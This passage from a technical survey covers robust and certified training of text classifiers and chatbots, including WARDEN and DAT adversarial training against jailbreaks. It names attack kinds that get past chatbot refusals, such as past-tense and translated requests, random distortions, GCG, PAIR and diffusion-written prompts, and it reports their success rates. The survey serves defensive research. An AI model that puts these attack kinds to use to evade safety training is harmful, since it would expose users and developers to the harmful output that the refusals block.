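The logarithmic term is a standard result, and *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) derives it for general losses. The worst distribution multiplies each example's weight by exp(L/λ) and rescales the weights to sum to 1. This is called exponential tilting, and λ acts as a temperature. *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning using Hardness Weighted Sampling* (2020) shows that the gradient of the robust loss is the average of the examples' ordinary gradients under the new weights, so training can compute the usual gradients and weight them.

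For three examples with losses of 0.1, 0.5 and 3, tilting has these effects:

| | No tilting | Temperature 3 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the example with loss 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Weight of the example with loss 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Weight of the example with loss 3 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Average loss | 1.2 | 1.79 | 2.68 |
| KL divergence from equal weights | 0 | 0.10 | 0.65 |

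At temperature 1, the average of exp(L) is 7.61 and its logarithm is 2.03. Adding λr = 0.65 gives 2.68, which matches the average loss under the new weights. Once r reaches log 3, or about 1.10, the adversary can put all the weight on the third example.

Reweighting may not make a classifier more robust. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) consider the error rate, where each example's loss is 0 or 1. The adversary gains only by shifting weight from correctly classified examples to misclassified ones, so the worst-case error rate depends only on the ordinary one. With a KL radius of 0.1, an ordinary error rate of 10% gives a worst case of about 26%, and 20% gives about 40%. The classifier with the lowest ordinary error rate therefore also has the lowest worst-case error rate, unless the adversary can drive the worst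 case to 100%.

Training instead uses a smooth loss, and with that loss the weights do change the result. But for models with a single output number, Hu, Niu and colleagues prove that any stopping point of reweighted training is also a stopping point of ordinary training with a steeper loss. A steeper loss reacts more strongly to outliers, such as mislabelled examples. Attack success rates are also averages of zeros and ones, so for a fixed list of attacked prompts, reweighting would not change which model scores best, though it could still help training reach a better model.

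### WARDEN

WARDEN, the method in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, applies KL reweighting to continuous adversarial training for chatbots. For each batch, it runs the embedding search of an existing method (CAT, CAPO or MixAT) and records the loss Lᵢ of each of the B attacked examples. It then replaces their average with

λr + (λ + κ) log [ (1/B) Σᵢ exp( Lᵢ/(λ + κ) ) ]

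The small constant κ stops the temperature from reaching zero, where the formula breaks down. Any utility loss on harmless conversations is still averaged as usual. The adversary reweights examples only within a batch, so it can't shift weight to a harder example in another batch.

One version updates λ by gradient steps, starting from 5. The other solves for the best λ at every step by bisection, which repeatedly halves the interval that contains the answer. The developers most often set r to 0.1, which corresponds to a temperature of about 3 for the three losses in the table.

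They tested the models on 40 harmful requests with four attacks: the plain request, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG. The table shows the average attack success rate, followed in brackets by the share of 40 harmless requests answered:

| Model | Base method | Without WARDEN | λ learned | λ solved at each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | CAT | 7.5% (90%) | 3.9% (100%) | 6.3% (97.5%) |
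| | CAPO | 22.6% (97.5%) | 19.8% (55%) | 12.1% (47.5%) |
| | MixAT | 1.3% (97.5%) | 0% (100%) | – |
| Mistral-7B | CAT | 10.0% (100%) | 5.6% (95%) | 5.8% (95%) |
| | CAPO | 44.1% (97.5%) | 38.6% (95%) | 20.6% (95%) |
| Llama-2-7B | CAT | 10.6% (97.5%) | 7.8% (97.5%) | 6.5% (97.5%) |
| | CAPO | 0% (85%) | 0.3% (97.5%) | 0.1% (97.5%) |
| Llama-3-8B | CAT | 6.3% (100%) | 0% (65%) | 4.5% (100%) |
| | MixAT | 3.1% (90%) | 1.3% (100%) | – |

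The best result was for CAPO on Mistral, where solving for λ halved the attack success rate with almost no increase in refusals. On Zephyr, the same version also nearly halved it, but the model refused more than half of the harmless requests. Most of the other differences are small. With 40 requests, one more success for a single attack raises the four-attack average by about 0.6 points. The CAT models without WARDEN are the developers' own reproductions. The released CAT version of Llama-3 had an attack success rate of 1.3% and answered 85% of the harmless requests, so it was more robust than the WARDEN model with λ solved at each step but refused more.

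The temperature λ matters a great deal. On Mistral, fixing it at 5 gave CAPO an average attack success rate of 53.6%, worse than without reweighting. A radius of about 0.1 gave the best robustness. Larger radii reduced robustness, and the developers suggest this is because training then concentrates on too few examples.

They say the method needs compute comparable to that of the base methods but report no running times. This is plausible because the added calculation uses only losses that training has already computed. They also acknowledge that giving more weight to hard examples from known attacks does not guarantee robustness to very different attacks.

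### A distribution around each input

Adversarial Distributional Training (ADT), a method for images, has a similar name but a different adversary. In *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, the training images keep their equal weights, and the adversary chooses a distribution p of perturbations δ around each one:

max over p of { E_p[L(θ, x + δ, y)] + λH(p) }

H(p) is the entropy, which is higher when p is more spread out. Without this term, the adversary would put all the probability on the worst perturbation, and the method would reduce to ordinary adversarial training. If p can be any distribution, the adversary's best choice is proportional to exp(L/λ). This is the same exponential tilting as in a KL ball, applied to the versions of one input instead of to the examples in the data.

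In its simplest form, ADT draws perturbations from a normal distribution, squashes them into the L-infinity ball, and adjusts the distribution's mean and spread over seven gradient steps. Each step uses five samples, so training takes about five times as long as with PGD. On CIFAR-10 at the usual radius of 8/255, a model trained with ADT classified 50.56% of images correctly under every attack in a varied group, compared with 48.26% for one trained with PGD. The two models had almost the same accuracy on unperturbed images.

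ADT needs a special version of Danskin's theorem, which requires the probability densities to be bounded and to vary smoothly. The special version is unnecessary for a finite set of texts, because the set of all distributions over those texts is compact. A developer with a few dozen rewrites of a request could compute the tilted weights exactly.

### Sampling new prompts

Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT) addresses kinds of requests that are missing from the training data, which reweighting leaves uncovered. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, motivate it with two earlier findings that some chatbots that refuse a harmful request will answer it in the past tense or in a language with little training data. These prompts are natural text and need no optimisation against a particular model, so a better search around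 the original requests may never reach them.

DAT generates new prompts by working backwards from the reply. It uses LLaDA, a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage. Given a harmful reply, LLaDA can write prompts that might have led to it. Training works as follows:

1. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, fix a compliant reply and sample 1,000 prompts for it.
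2. Run the target model on these prompts, have a judge score its answers for harmfulness, and keep the 16 prompts with the highest scores.
3. Starting from each kept prompt, search for a harmful change to the embeddings, as in CAT.
4. Update the model with CAT's "toward" and "away" losses, while keeping it close to the original model on harmless conversations.

DAT's full objective averages over prompts and maximises only over the embedding change. It has no ambiguity set, so the adversary does not choose a worst-case distribution. DAT is instead meant to replace a narrow sample of harmful prompts with a more representative one.

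### What the risk bound covers

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues prove a bound on the difference between two risks. R_true is the expected worst loss when prompts come from the true distribution of prompts for each harmful reply, and R_gen is the same quantity with prompts from the generator. For any fixed parameters,

|R_true − R_gen| ≤ 2Mε

M is a limit on the size of the loss. Here ε is the average total variation distance between the two distributions, not a radius. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of prompts. The proof uses the fact that if a quantity always lies between −M and M, its averages under two distributions differ by at most 2M times their total variation distance.

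The bound is informative only if ε is well below 1. Suppose the loss stays between −5 and 5, and the generator never produces some kinds of prompt that make up 40% of the true distribution. Then ε is at least 0.4, and the bound is at least 4. At ε = 1, the bound is 10, the full range of the loss. Nobody has measured ε for LLaDA, and the true distribution of harmful prompts is unknown.

The training also departs from the theorem's assumptions:

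- The loss is a difference of log-probabilities, which has no limit in either direction. The proof suggests clipping it, but DAT removes the loss thresholds that CAT used, because this improved robustness.
- Keeping 16 of 1,000 samples changes the distribution. Equal weights on the 16 have a total variation distance of 0.984 from equal weights on all 1,000. The filter may bring the prompts closer to those that really elicit harm, but the theorem doesn't show this.
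- The theorem uses the true distribution of harmful replies, while training uses replies for only 100 behaviours.

The embedding search has a nominal radius of 10⁷, which is effectively no limit. If δ can be anything, x + δ can be any list of embeddings of the same length as x. An exact search would then find the same worst loss from every prompt of that length, and the choice of prompts would hardly matter. It matters in practice because the search takes only 20 steps on Llama and 40 on Qwen, so its result depends on where it starts.

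### What the new prompts achieved

The main test used 100 harmful behaviours and five attacks, four of which appear below. Best-of-N tries 1,000 random distortions of the request, such as scrambled words and changed capitals. Inpainting uses 1,024 prompts written by a diffusion model. The fifth attack, which samples 1,000 answers to the plain request, rarely worked after adversarial training. These are the results for Llama3-8B:

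| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any of five | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

At least one attack succeeded for 36% of behaviours against DAT, compared with 77% for MixAT and 88% for CAT. DAT answered as many of the safe XSTest prompts as CAT, but far fewer than the original model. On Qwen2.5-14B, the combined attack success rate was 18% for DAT and 75% for MixAT.

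Nearly all of this advantage appears under the inpainting attack, which uses the same technique that produced DAT's training prompts. CAT and MixAT did about as well as DAT under the other attacks in the table. The result is still useful, because the test requests came from a different benchmark and inpainting prompts that work on one model often work on others. But it does not show that DAT covers natural language in general, and Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues report no test on past-tense or translated requests.

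Akhondzadeh and colleagues found DAT more vulnerable to PAIR than the original tests did. The attack succeeded in over a third of their cases on both models, compared with 8% on Llama and 0% on Qwen in the original tests. Differences in how the two groups ran the attack may explain much of the gap.

Training on the diffusion prompts without the embedding search gave the lowest success rate for inpainting attacks, but left the model vulnerable to random distortions. The two parts of DAT therefore protect against different attacks, much as rewrites and embedding changes did in MixAT.

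Training on more prompts also helped. As the number kept per behaviour rose from 1 to 16, the success rate of inpainting fell from 54% to 22%, while the share of XSTest prompts answered stayed at around 40%. The choice of prompts mattered even more than the number. Inpainting succeeded for 61% of behaviours when training kept the 16 least effective of the 1,000 samples, compared with 22% for the 16 most effective and 54% for a single effective prompt. There was no comparison with 16 randomly chosen samples. That would have been closer to the theorem's setting and would have helped to separate the benefit of a faithful generator from the benefit of choosing its most harmful prompts.

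## Training with provable bounds over all edits

Because a search can miss the worst text, certified training minimises an upper bound on the loss instead. If B(θ, x, y) is at least as large as the loss at every member of U(x), the objective is

min over θ of E [ (1 − κ)·L(θ, x, y) + κ·B(θ, x, y) ]

The weight κ, between 0 and 1, balances the ordinary loss against the bound. After training, the same calculation can show that the correct label has the highest score for every input in U(x), so no attack limited to U(x) can make the model misclassify.

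### Boxes around word vectors

Jia and colleagues compute B for substitution sets by interval bound propagation (IBP), a method first used on images. It finds a lowest and a highest possible value for every unit, one layer at a time:

1. **Word vectors.** For each position and each coordinate, take the lowest and highest value among the permitted words. These ranges form a box that contains all the permitted vectors.
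2. **Linear layer.** If the box has centre c and half-widths r, a unit that computes a·x + b lies within |a|·r of a·c + b.
3. **ReLU.** Apply it to both ends of the range, since it never decreases.
4. **Pooling.** Average the lower ends over all positions, then the upper ends. For max pooling, take the largest lower end and the largest upper end.
5. **Loss.** Give the correct label its lowest score and every other label its highest, and compute the loss from those.

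In the example review "good film", "good" may become "fine" and "film" may become "movie". The embeddings (a, b) are (2, 1) for "good", (1, 0) for "fine", (1, 3) for "film" and (1, −1) for "movie". The network computes two units for each word, p = ReLU(a − b) and q = ReLU(b), and averages each over the two words. The score is twice the average p plus the average q, minus 0.5, and a positive score means a positive review.

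| | First word | Second word | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 to 2 | 1 | |
| b | 0 to 1 | −1 to 3 | |
| a − b | 0 to 2 | −2 to 2 | |
| p | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| q | 0 to 1 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 2 |

IBP's lower bound on the score is 2 × 0 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, so IBP cannot certify this review. Yet the four real texts score between 2 and 3, with "fine film" the lowest. The bound on the loss is 0.97, and the true worst loss is 0.13.

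Part of this gap arises because both boxes contain the point (1, 1), although no word has that embedding. In the first word's box, this point combines a coordinate of "fine" with one of "good", and in the second word's box, it lies halfway between "film" and "movie". With both words at (1, 1), the score is 0.5, the lowest anywhere in the boxes. The rest of the gap arises because IBP bounds each unit separately. It sets p and q to zero together, although p is zero only when b is at least a, and q is zero only when b is at most zero.

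Jia and colleagues reduce the first kind of slack by passing each word vector through a small trained layer before drawing the box. In the example, "good" and "fine" differ along a diagonal, so a layer that rotated this diagonal onto one axis would shrink the first box to a line between the two words. Without the layer, or with the boxes drawn before it, no convolutional network exceeded 52.2% certified accuracy on their development data.

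They also derived rules for operations that image classifiers had not needed. When two ranges are multiplied, the largest and smallest possible products are among the four products of their endpoints. This rule covers the gates of an LSTM (a recurrent network). An attention weight is highest when its own score is at its upper bound and all the other scores are at their lower bounds.

On IMDB film reviews, with up to eight substitutes per word, the results on 1,000 test reviews were:

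| Training | CNN, genetic attack | CNN, certified | LSTM, genetic attack | LSTM, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| With random substitutions added | 35.2% | 0.3% | 33.0% | 0.0% |
| With interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% | 64.7% | 63.0% |

The true worst-case accuracy of the bound-trained convolutional network (CNN) on these reviews is therefore between 74.2% and 75.0%. For the network trained on random substitutions, it is between 0.3% and 35.2%. IBP gives loose bounds on networks trained without it and tight bounds on networks trained with it.

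Training with bounds lowered ordinary accuracy from 89% to 81%. The bound-trained network reached only 86% even on its unaltered training reviews, and making it deeper or wider did not help. An epoch took two to four times as long as in ordinary training. Certifying the 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the genetic attack took over three hours. Training worked best when the boxes started small and grew to full size. Using full-size boxes from the start lowered certified accuracy by five points.

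The certificate covers every combination of the listed substitutes and no other edit. A trivial way to get the same guarantee is to give the same embedding to all words linked by a chain of substitutions. Jia and colleagues found that this would give a single embedding to 19,122 of their 50,000 words, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

### A budget on the number of substitutions

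Boxes suit an adversary who may change every word. If the adversary may change only a few, a box at each position still includes texts in which every position has changed. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, use a tighter shape for a budget of δ substitutions. They take the M texts that differ from x by a single substitution and move each one δ times as far from x. They then bound the convex hull of x and the M resulting points, a set they call a simplex.

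The simplex contains every permitted text. Suppose δ substitutions at different positions change the embeddings by d₁, …, d_δ. The altered text is x + d₁ + … + d_δ, which is the average of the stretched points x + δ·d₁, …, x + δ·d_δ. For a text with fewer substitutions, each stretched point still has weight 1/δ, and the remaining weight goes on x.

A linear unit's lowest and highest outputs over a convex hull occur at the hull's corners, so Huang and colleagues run each corner through the first layer and record each unit's lowest and highest values. They then propagate these ranges through the later layers as ordinary intervals.

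For example, an attacker can swap up to two words in a twenty-word input, and a first-layer unit sums contributions from all the words. Swapping one of the words can raise the unit by up to 0.5, and swapping any other can raise it by up to 0.1. The true maximum increase is therefore 0.6. Boxes allow all twenty swaps at once, so they give 0.5 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.4. The simplex gives 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 because it counts the 0.5 swap twice.

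Huang and colleagues compared this training with adversarial training that used HotFlip as its search. They then tried every permitted text, so the "all texts" columns give the true worst-case accuracy. SST is a collection of sentences from film reviews, and AG News sorts news items into four topics. The typos replace a character with a neighbour on the keyboard:

| Permitted changes | Adversarial: unaltered | HotFlip | All texts | Certified: unaltered | HotFlip | All texts |
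|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, 3 typos | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| SST, 3 synonyms | 85.0% | 76.8% | 74.6% | 81.7% | 77.2% | 76.5% |
| AG News, 2 typos | 90.5% | 85.5% | 81.6% | 87.6% | 87.1% | 87.1% |

With three typos, adversarial training looked slightly more robust than training with bounds when tested with HotFlip, but it was actually far less robust. The two methods were nearly equal on synonym substitutions, where an SST sentence had only up to 5,136 versions, compared with up to 1,436,026 for typos. Bounds are therefore most useful when the perturbation set is too large for an attack to search well.

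The tightness of the bounds also depends on the embeddings. Word vectors that place synonyms close together increased the number of sentences IBP could verify by up to 33.2%, and the largest gain was for a network with ordinary training.

### A3T

A simplex requires every altered text to have the same length as x. The programmed transformations of Zhang and colleagues include deletions and insertions, so their training method, A3T (augmented abstract adversarial training), combines a search with a bound:

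1. Divide the transformations by hand into those to search, such as deleting a stop word ("the", "is"), and those to bound, such as synonym swaps.
2. Search the first group for the most harmful texts, either with HotFlip or by trying them all.
3. Around each text found, build a simplex for the second group and compute the bound on the loss.
4. Train on the highest of these bounds.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the simplex contains every text the second group can produce, but this doesn't make the training loss an upper bound for the whole set. Suppose only two deletions are possible. After the first, the worst choice of synonyms gives a loss of 0.6, and the computed bound is 0.9. After the second, the worst loss is 1.2. If the search returns only the first deletion, training uses 0.9, which is below the true worst loss of 1.2. If the second deletion's worst loss were 0.7 instead, 0.9 would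 be an upper bound for the whole set.

The proof of robustness therefore came from testing every permitted text after training. These are the resulting worst-case accuracies, with A3T using the exhaustive version of step 2:

| Permitted changes | Ordinary training | HotFlip only | A3T |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News: 2 insertions and 2 replacements, in the first 30 characters | 59.0% | 82.6% | 86.5% |
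| SST: 2 stop-word deletions, 2 repeated words and 2 synonyms | 42.4% | 51.0% | 59.8% |
| SST: 1 inserted and 1 replaced character | 24.4% | 33.4% | 55.2% |

Swapping adjacent characters keeps the length the same, so for swaps and replacements the simplex could cover everything. On AG News, bounds alone gave a worst-case accuracy of 86.9%, as good as A3T. On SST they gave 47.0%, but ordinary accuracy fell to 58.8%, compared with 70.2% for A3T. (The paper prints a worst-case accuracy of 48.7% for A3T here, but the gains it reports imply 38.7%, in which case bounds alone were more robust.)

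### Recurrent networks

A3T does not work for recurrent networks, because its simplex needs a linear first layer that takes the whole text as input. In 2021 the same three researchers published ARC (Abstractive Recursive Certification), which certifies LSTMs against programmed transformations. A recurrent network processes text from left to right, so edited texts that begin the same way share their early hidden states, and ARC relies on this.

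For replacements and deletions, the recursion resembles the exact method for additive classifiers. Let H(i, j) be a box that contains every hidden state the network can reach after the first i words of x with j edits. It is the smallest box around three sets of states:

- those reached from H(i − 1, j) by reading word i,
- those reached from H(i − 1, j − 1) by reading any permitted replacement for word i, and
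- H(i − 1, j − 1) itself, for deleting word i.

Each box covers all the texts that pass through it, so the network does not have to run on each edited text separately. If the correct label has the highest score throughout the final boxes, the classifier is provably right on every text in the set. Deletions cause no difficulty because i counts words of the original text.

The slack grows with each step because the merged box also contains states that no text produces, and the next step starts from that box. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) note in *S-GBT* that ARC becomes less effective as the number of permitted substitutions rises.

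Their own method limits how sharply the output can respond to the embeddings. Suppose Mⱼ bounds the slope of an output F in coordinate j, and Tⱼₖ bounds its second derivative in coordinates j and k. Moving the embeddings by δ then changes the output by at most

Σⱼ Mⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|

Training adds a penalty on these bounds. An earlier method, from *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025), penalises only the slopes.

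Bouri and colleagues report 90.7% "certified robust accuracy" for a convolutional network that sorts questions by topic, but this is accuracy under an attack. They also counted only inputs that the network classified correctly before the attack. Its ordinary accuracy was 63.3%, so it still classified about 57% of all inputs correctly under attack. For LSTMs, they compute the second-derivative bound only for the last step in each reading direction, so it doesn't limit the effect of edits throughout a text.

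### Insertions and deletions

Inserting one character at the start of a text moves every other character one place to the right. The box for position i would then have to contain the character that used to be at i − 1, and the text is now one position longer. Even without insertions, if an adversary may substitute any character at any position, every position has the same box, and together these boxes contain every text of that length.

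One workaround is to run every edited text through the network up to the pooling layer, where length no longer matters, and put a box around the outputs there. But an AG News item can have 85,686 versions within one edit, so this takes about as long as testing every version.

Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, instead bound how much a single edit can change the output. Their method, LipsLev, finds a constant G such that, for any texts P and Q and for the margin g between the correct label's score and another label's,

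|g(P) − g(Q)| ≤ G × d(P, Q)

where d is the Levenshtein distance. If the margin on a text is g, no wrong label can overtake the correct one within g/G edits. The certified radius is this number rounded down, for whichever wrong label gives the smallest value.

For a network with one convolutional layer, G is the product of three numbers:

- **Embeddings.** Replacing a character moves one vector by at most the largest distance between two embeddings. Inserting or deleting one adds or removes a vector no longer than the longest embedding. The constant is the larger of these two limits.
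- **Convolution.** A window of q characters uses each vector q times, with a different weight matrix each time. The constant is the sum of the sizes of these matrices.
- **Output.** The network adds up its vectors over all positions, so a shift alone changes nothing. The constant is the distance between the two labels' output weights.

LipsLev uses the ERP distance to compare layer outputs of different lengths. This distance is the smallest total over all ways of aligning two lists of vectors, where each pair adds the distance between its vectors and each unpaired vector adds its norm. ReLU cannot increase this distance.

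If the three constants are 1.5, 1 and 2, then G = 3. A margin of 7 certifies two edits, since two edits can lower it by at most 6.

In training, LipsLev divides each layer by its constant, which keeps G at 1 or below. Penalizing G in the loss instead worked badly. On SST, weak penalties left the network with almost no certified accuracy. In one version, the strongest penalty gave 56.2% ordinary and 55.7% certified accuracy, but a classifier that always gives the more common label scores 55.7% on both. Certified accuracy therefore means little unless it is compared with that of such a classifier.

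The best AG News model had an ordinary accuracy of 74.80%. Its other results, with Charmer as the attack, were:

| | Distance 1 | Distance 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under Charmer | 62.20% | 46.47% |
| True accuracy, from testing every text | 62.07% | too slow to compute |
| Certified by LipsLev | 38.80% | 13.93% |
| Certified by IBP after pooling | 29.10% | not possible |

LipsLev certifies each text in a single pass, which took 0.0097 seconds on average, compared with 29 seconds for testing every text and 32 for IBP. That makes it about 3,000 times faster. (The paper's claim of four orders of magnitude holds for its two other AG News models.)

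LipsLev's bound is still loose. At distance 1 the model is robust on 62% of the items, but LipsLev proves this for only 39%. The constraint on G also lowers accuracy, since Huang and colleagues' character-level network reached 89.5% on AG News with ordinary training.

Longer texts were easier to certify. Certified AG News items averaged 259 characters and the others 228. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest this is because one character matters less to the meaning of a long text. Summing over positions may also help, because the margin can grow with text length while the bound on one edit stays the same.

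### Depth and attention

IBP ignores how units depend on each other, and the resulting error compounds from layer to layer. Suppose u and v each lie between 0 and 1. One layer computes s = u + v and t = u − v, and the next recovers u as (s + t)/2 and v as (s − t)/2, so together the two layers change nothing. IBP puts s between 0 and 2 and t between −1 and 1, so it puts the recovered u between −0.5 and 1.5, twice the original range. Ten such pairs of layers make the range 1,024 times as wide.

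Huang and colleagues tested only shallow networks and expected the bounds to be looser in deeper ones. With LipsLev, both ordinary and certified accuracy fell as the number of convolutional layers rose from one to four. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suspect this is because the training signal weakens as it passes back through the constrained layers.

Attention, the main component of transformers, adds another kind of slack to the bounds. An attention head outputs a weighted average of the words' values, and an edit can change a word's weight and value together. Suppose the first of two words can be A, with weight 1 and value 1, or B, with weight 3 and value 0, while the second is fixed, with weight 1 and value 0. The head outputs 0.5 with A and 0 with B. A bound that treats weights and values separately combines B's share of the weight, 0.75, with A's value, 1, and gives a maximum of 0.75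 instead of 0.5.

*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) shows that the main difficulty comes from how the attention head computes its weights. Each weight depends on the product of a query, computed from the word being updated, and a key, computed from the word it attends to. When the query and key both vary within boxes, finding the worst output is NP-hard even with two words. Unless P = NP, no efficient method can always approximate the worst output to within 1/200 of the output's range once the scores that determine the weights can change by a moderate amount.

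For listed substitutions, however, the worst case for one head can be computed exactly and efficiently. With the reading word fixed, the output can reach a level λ only if the sum of weight × (value − λ) over all the words can reach zero. This is easy to check because the largest term for each word can be chosen separately. Trying different values of λ quickly narrows down the worst case, and the method repeats this search for each option for the reading word. With twenty words and nine options each, every guess at λ involves at most 9 × 180 = 1,620 terms, although there are 9²⁰ possible texts. The method does not extend to later layers, where the vector at each position already depends on all the words.

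For words that vary continuously, Ataei computes an upper bound that accounts for the dependence between attention weights and values. Its error shrinks with the square of the perturbation size. CROWN, a standard method, bounds one operation at a time. Ataei's bound was tighter than CROWN's on every attention head in GPT-2 small, typically by a factor of 4 to 20.

Other researchers bounded whole transformer classifiers under synonym swaps, in work from 2020 and 2021 that Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite. According to Ataei, no existing verifier for attention guarantees how close its bound is to the true worst case. So when certification fails, it is unclear whether the model is fragile or the bound is loose.

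LipsLev cannot yet handle transformers at all. Standard attention has no finite limit on how fast its output can change, and a tokeniser may split a word quite differently after a single typo. (Certificates based on random noise avoid these problems, because they do not look inside the network.)

GPT-2 small, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each and about 124 million parameters, is the largest model in any of these experiments. Ataei bounded its heads one at a time, under continuous perturbations, and did not certify the model's final output. The text classifiers with certified accuracies were much smaller. LipsLev's main results, for example, come from networks with one convolutional layer of 100 units. The chatbots that developers have trained against searched or continuous attacks have between 2 and 27 billion parameters.

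## Certificates from random deletion and substitution

Unlike interval bounds and LipsLev, randomised smoothing only needs to run the classifier. It makes many randomly altered copies of a text, classifies each one and returns the label with the most votes. The certificate guarantees that no permitted edit changes that label.

This works because similar texts produce many of the same copies. Suppose the method deletes each word independently with probability 0.9. "The film was good" and "the film was fine" differ only in the last word. In 90% of cases that word is deleted, and what remains of the two sentences then has the same distribution. The share of votes for any label can therefore differ by at most 10 percentage points. If 95% of the copies of the first sentence are labeled "positive", at least 85% of the copies of the second are too.

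The classifier that votes, called the base model, sees mostly fragments, and ordinary classifiers handle these badly. Developers therefore train it on random copies z of each text x:

min over θ of E [ L(θ, z, y) ]

Training with this objective does not require an inner maximisation to find the worst-case perturbation. In the early image experiments, training on random noise added little robustness, but those classifiers based each prediction on a single input. Here the guarantee comes from the vote, and most of the computation moves from training to prediction.

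### The RS-Del certificate

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, certify sequence classifiers against a limited number of insertions, deletions and replacements, although their noise consists only of deletions. Let p be the probability of deleting each word, m the label's share of the votes on x, and v the share it needs to win. With two labels and no preference between them, v is 0.5. The adversary turns x into x′ with a insertions, d deletions and s replacements. The derivation has five steps:

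1. **Separate the shared words.** The words that the adversary leaves alone appear in the same order in both texts. Apart from these, x has s + d words and x′ has s + a.
2. **Count the votes from shared words.** A copy of x contains only shared words if all s + d others disappear, which has probability pˢ⁺ᵈ. Every other copy might have voted for the label. At least m − (1 − pˢ⁺ᵈ) of the vote therefore comes from copies made up of shared words.
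3. **Carry these votes over to x′.** The altered text can produce the same copies by losing its own s + a other words. This multiplies each copy's probability by pᵃ⁻ᵈ, so the label's share on x′ is at least pᵃ⁻ᵈ × (m − 1 + pˢ⁺ᵈ).
4. **Find the worst mix of r edits.** With r insertions, the bound is m·pʳ. With r deletions, it is 1 − (1 − m)/pʳ. With r replacements, it is m − 1 + pʳ, and no other mix gives a lower value.
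5. **Solve for r.** The label still wins if m − 1 + pʳ ≥ v. Taking logarithms gives

radius = ⌊ log(1 + v − m) / log p ⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down.

When m = 0.95, v = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the ratio is log 0.55 / log 0.9 = 5.67, so the certificate covers five edits. The label keeps at least 54% of the vote after five edits, but the bound drops to 48% after six. With the same m and v but p = 0.5, the ratio is 0.86, so the certificate covers no edits.

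The largest possible radius, which requires a unanimous vote, is 6 for p = 0.9 and 68 for p = 0.99. A large radius therefore requires heavy deletion, which leaves too little of a short text to classify. At p = 0.9, a 20-word review keeps two words on average, and 12% of its copies are empty. If the base model labels an empty text negative, a positive 20-word review can get at most 88% of the vote, which limits its radius to 4. A 200-word review keeps 20 words on average, which may be enough to classify it.

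Huang and colleagues tested the method on malware detection, where the inputs are files of many thousands of bytes. On one dataset, deleting 99.5% of the bytes lowered accuracy only from 98.9% to 96.5%. The median certified radius was 137 bytes, one below the maximum for that deletion rate. Huang and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 91% at a radius of 128 bytes. For a 10-kilobyte file, a ball of that radius contains more than 10⁶⁰⁶ files, but certification took on the order of a thousand model calls. On a second dataset, deleting 99% of the bytes lowered accuracy more, from 98.9% to 86.9%.

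Lowering the threshold v also enlarges the radius. With m = 0.95 and p = 0.9, lowering v from 0.5 to 0.2 raises the radius from 5 to 13. The guarantee for the other label becomes smaller, because that label now needs 80% of the vote. This trade-off suits malware detection, because attackers want malicious files to pass as harmless and rarely the opposite. Adjusting the thresholds raised the median radius for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes at the same accuracy.

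Nobody can compute m exactly for a long text, because the number of possible copies doubles with each word. The method estimates m from a sample of copies and uses a lower confidence bound on m in the formula, so each certificate has a small, known chance of being wrong.

### Word edits in ordinary text

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, apply the deletion method to the words of English texts and extend it to more than two labels. If m₂ is the runner-up's share of the vote, the radius becomes

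⌊ log( (2 + m₂ − m)/2 ) / log p ⌋

With two labels, this matches the earlier formula for v = 0.5. If m is 0.95 and the remaining 0.05 is split equally among five other labels, m₂ is 0.01 and the radius at p = 0.9 rises from 5 to 6.

The base model was RoBERTa. Each text took 1,000 model calls for the prediction and 4,000 for the certificate, at a confidence level of 95%. The last column gives a minimum for certified accuracy at the median radius. At least half of the texts have that radius or more, so the minimum is 50% minus the error rate.

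| Dataset | Average words | Words deleted | Accuracy without smoothing | Accuracy with CERT-ED | Median radius | Certified accuracy at that radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 80% | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 | at least 43% |
| IMDB reviews | 231 | 90% | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 | at least 38% |
| Spam e-mails | 228 | 90% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 | at least 47% |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 270 | 90% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 | at least 48% |
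| SatNews (satirical news) | 385 | 95% | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 | at least 42% |

Film reviews and spam e-mails are about equally long, but the median radius is 2 for the reviews and 6 for the e-mails, so length alone does not explain these results. Huang and colleagues suggest that a single word such as "not" matters more in a review. A spam e-mail probably contains many separate signs of spam, so a random tenth of it is still enough to identify it.

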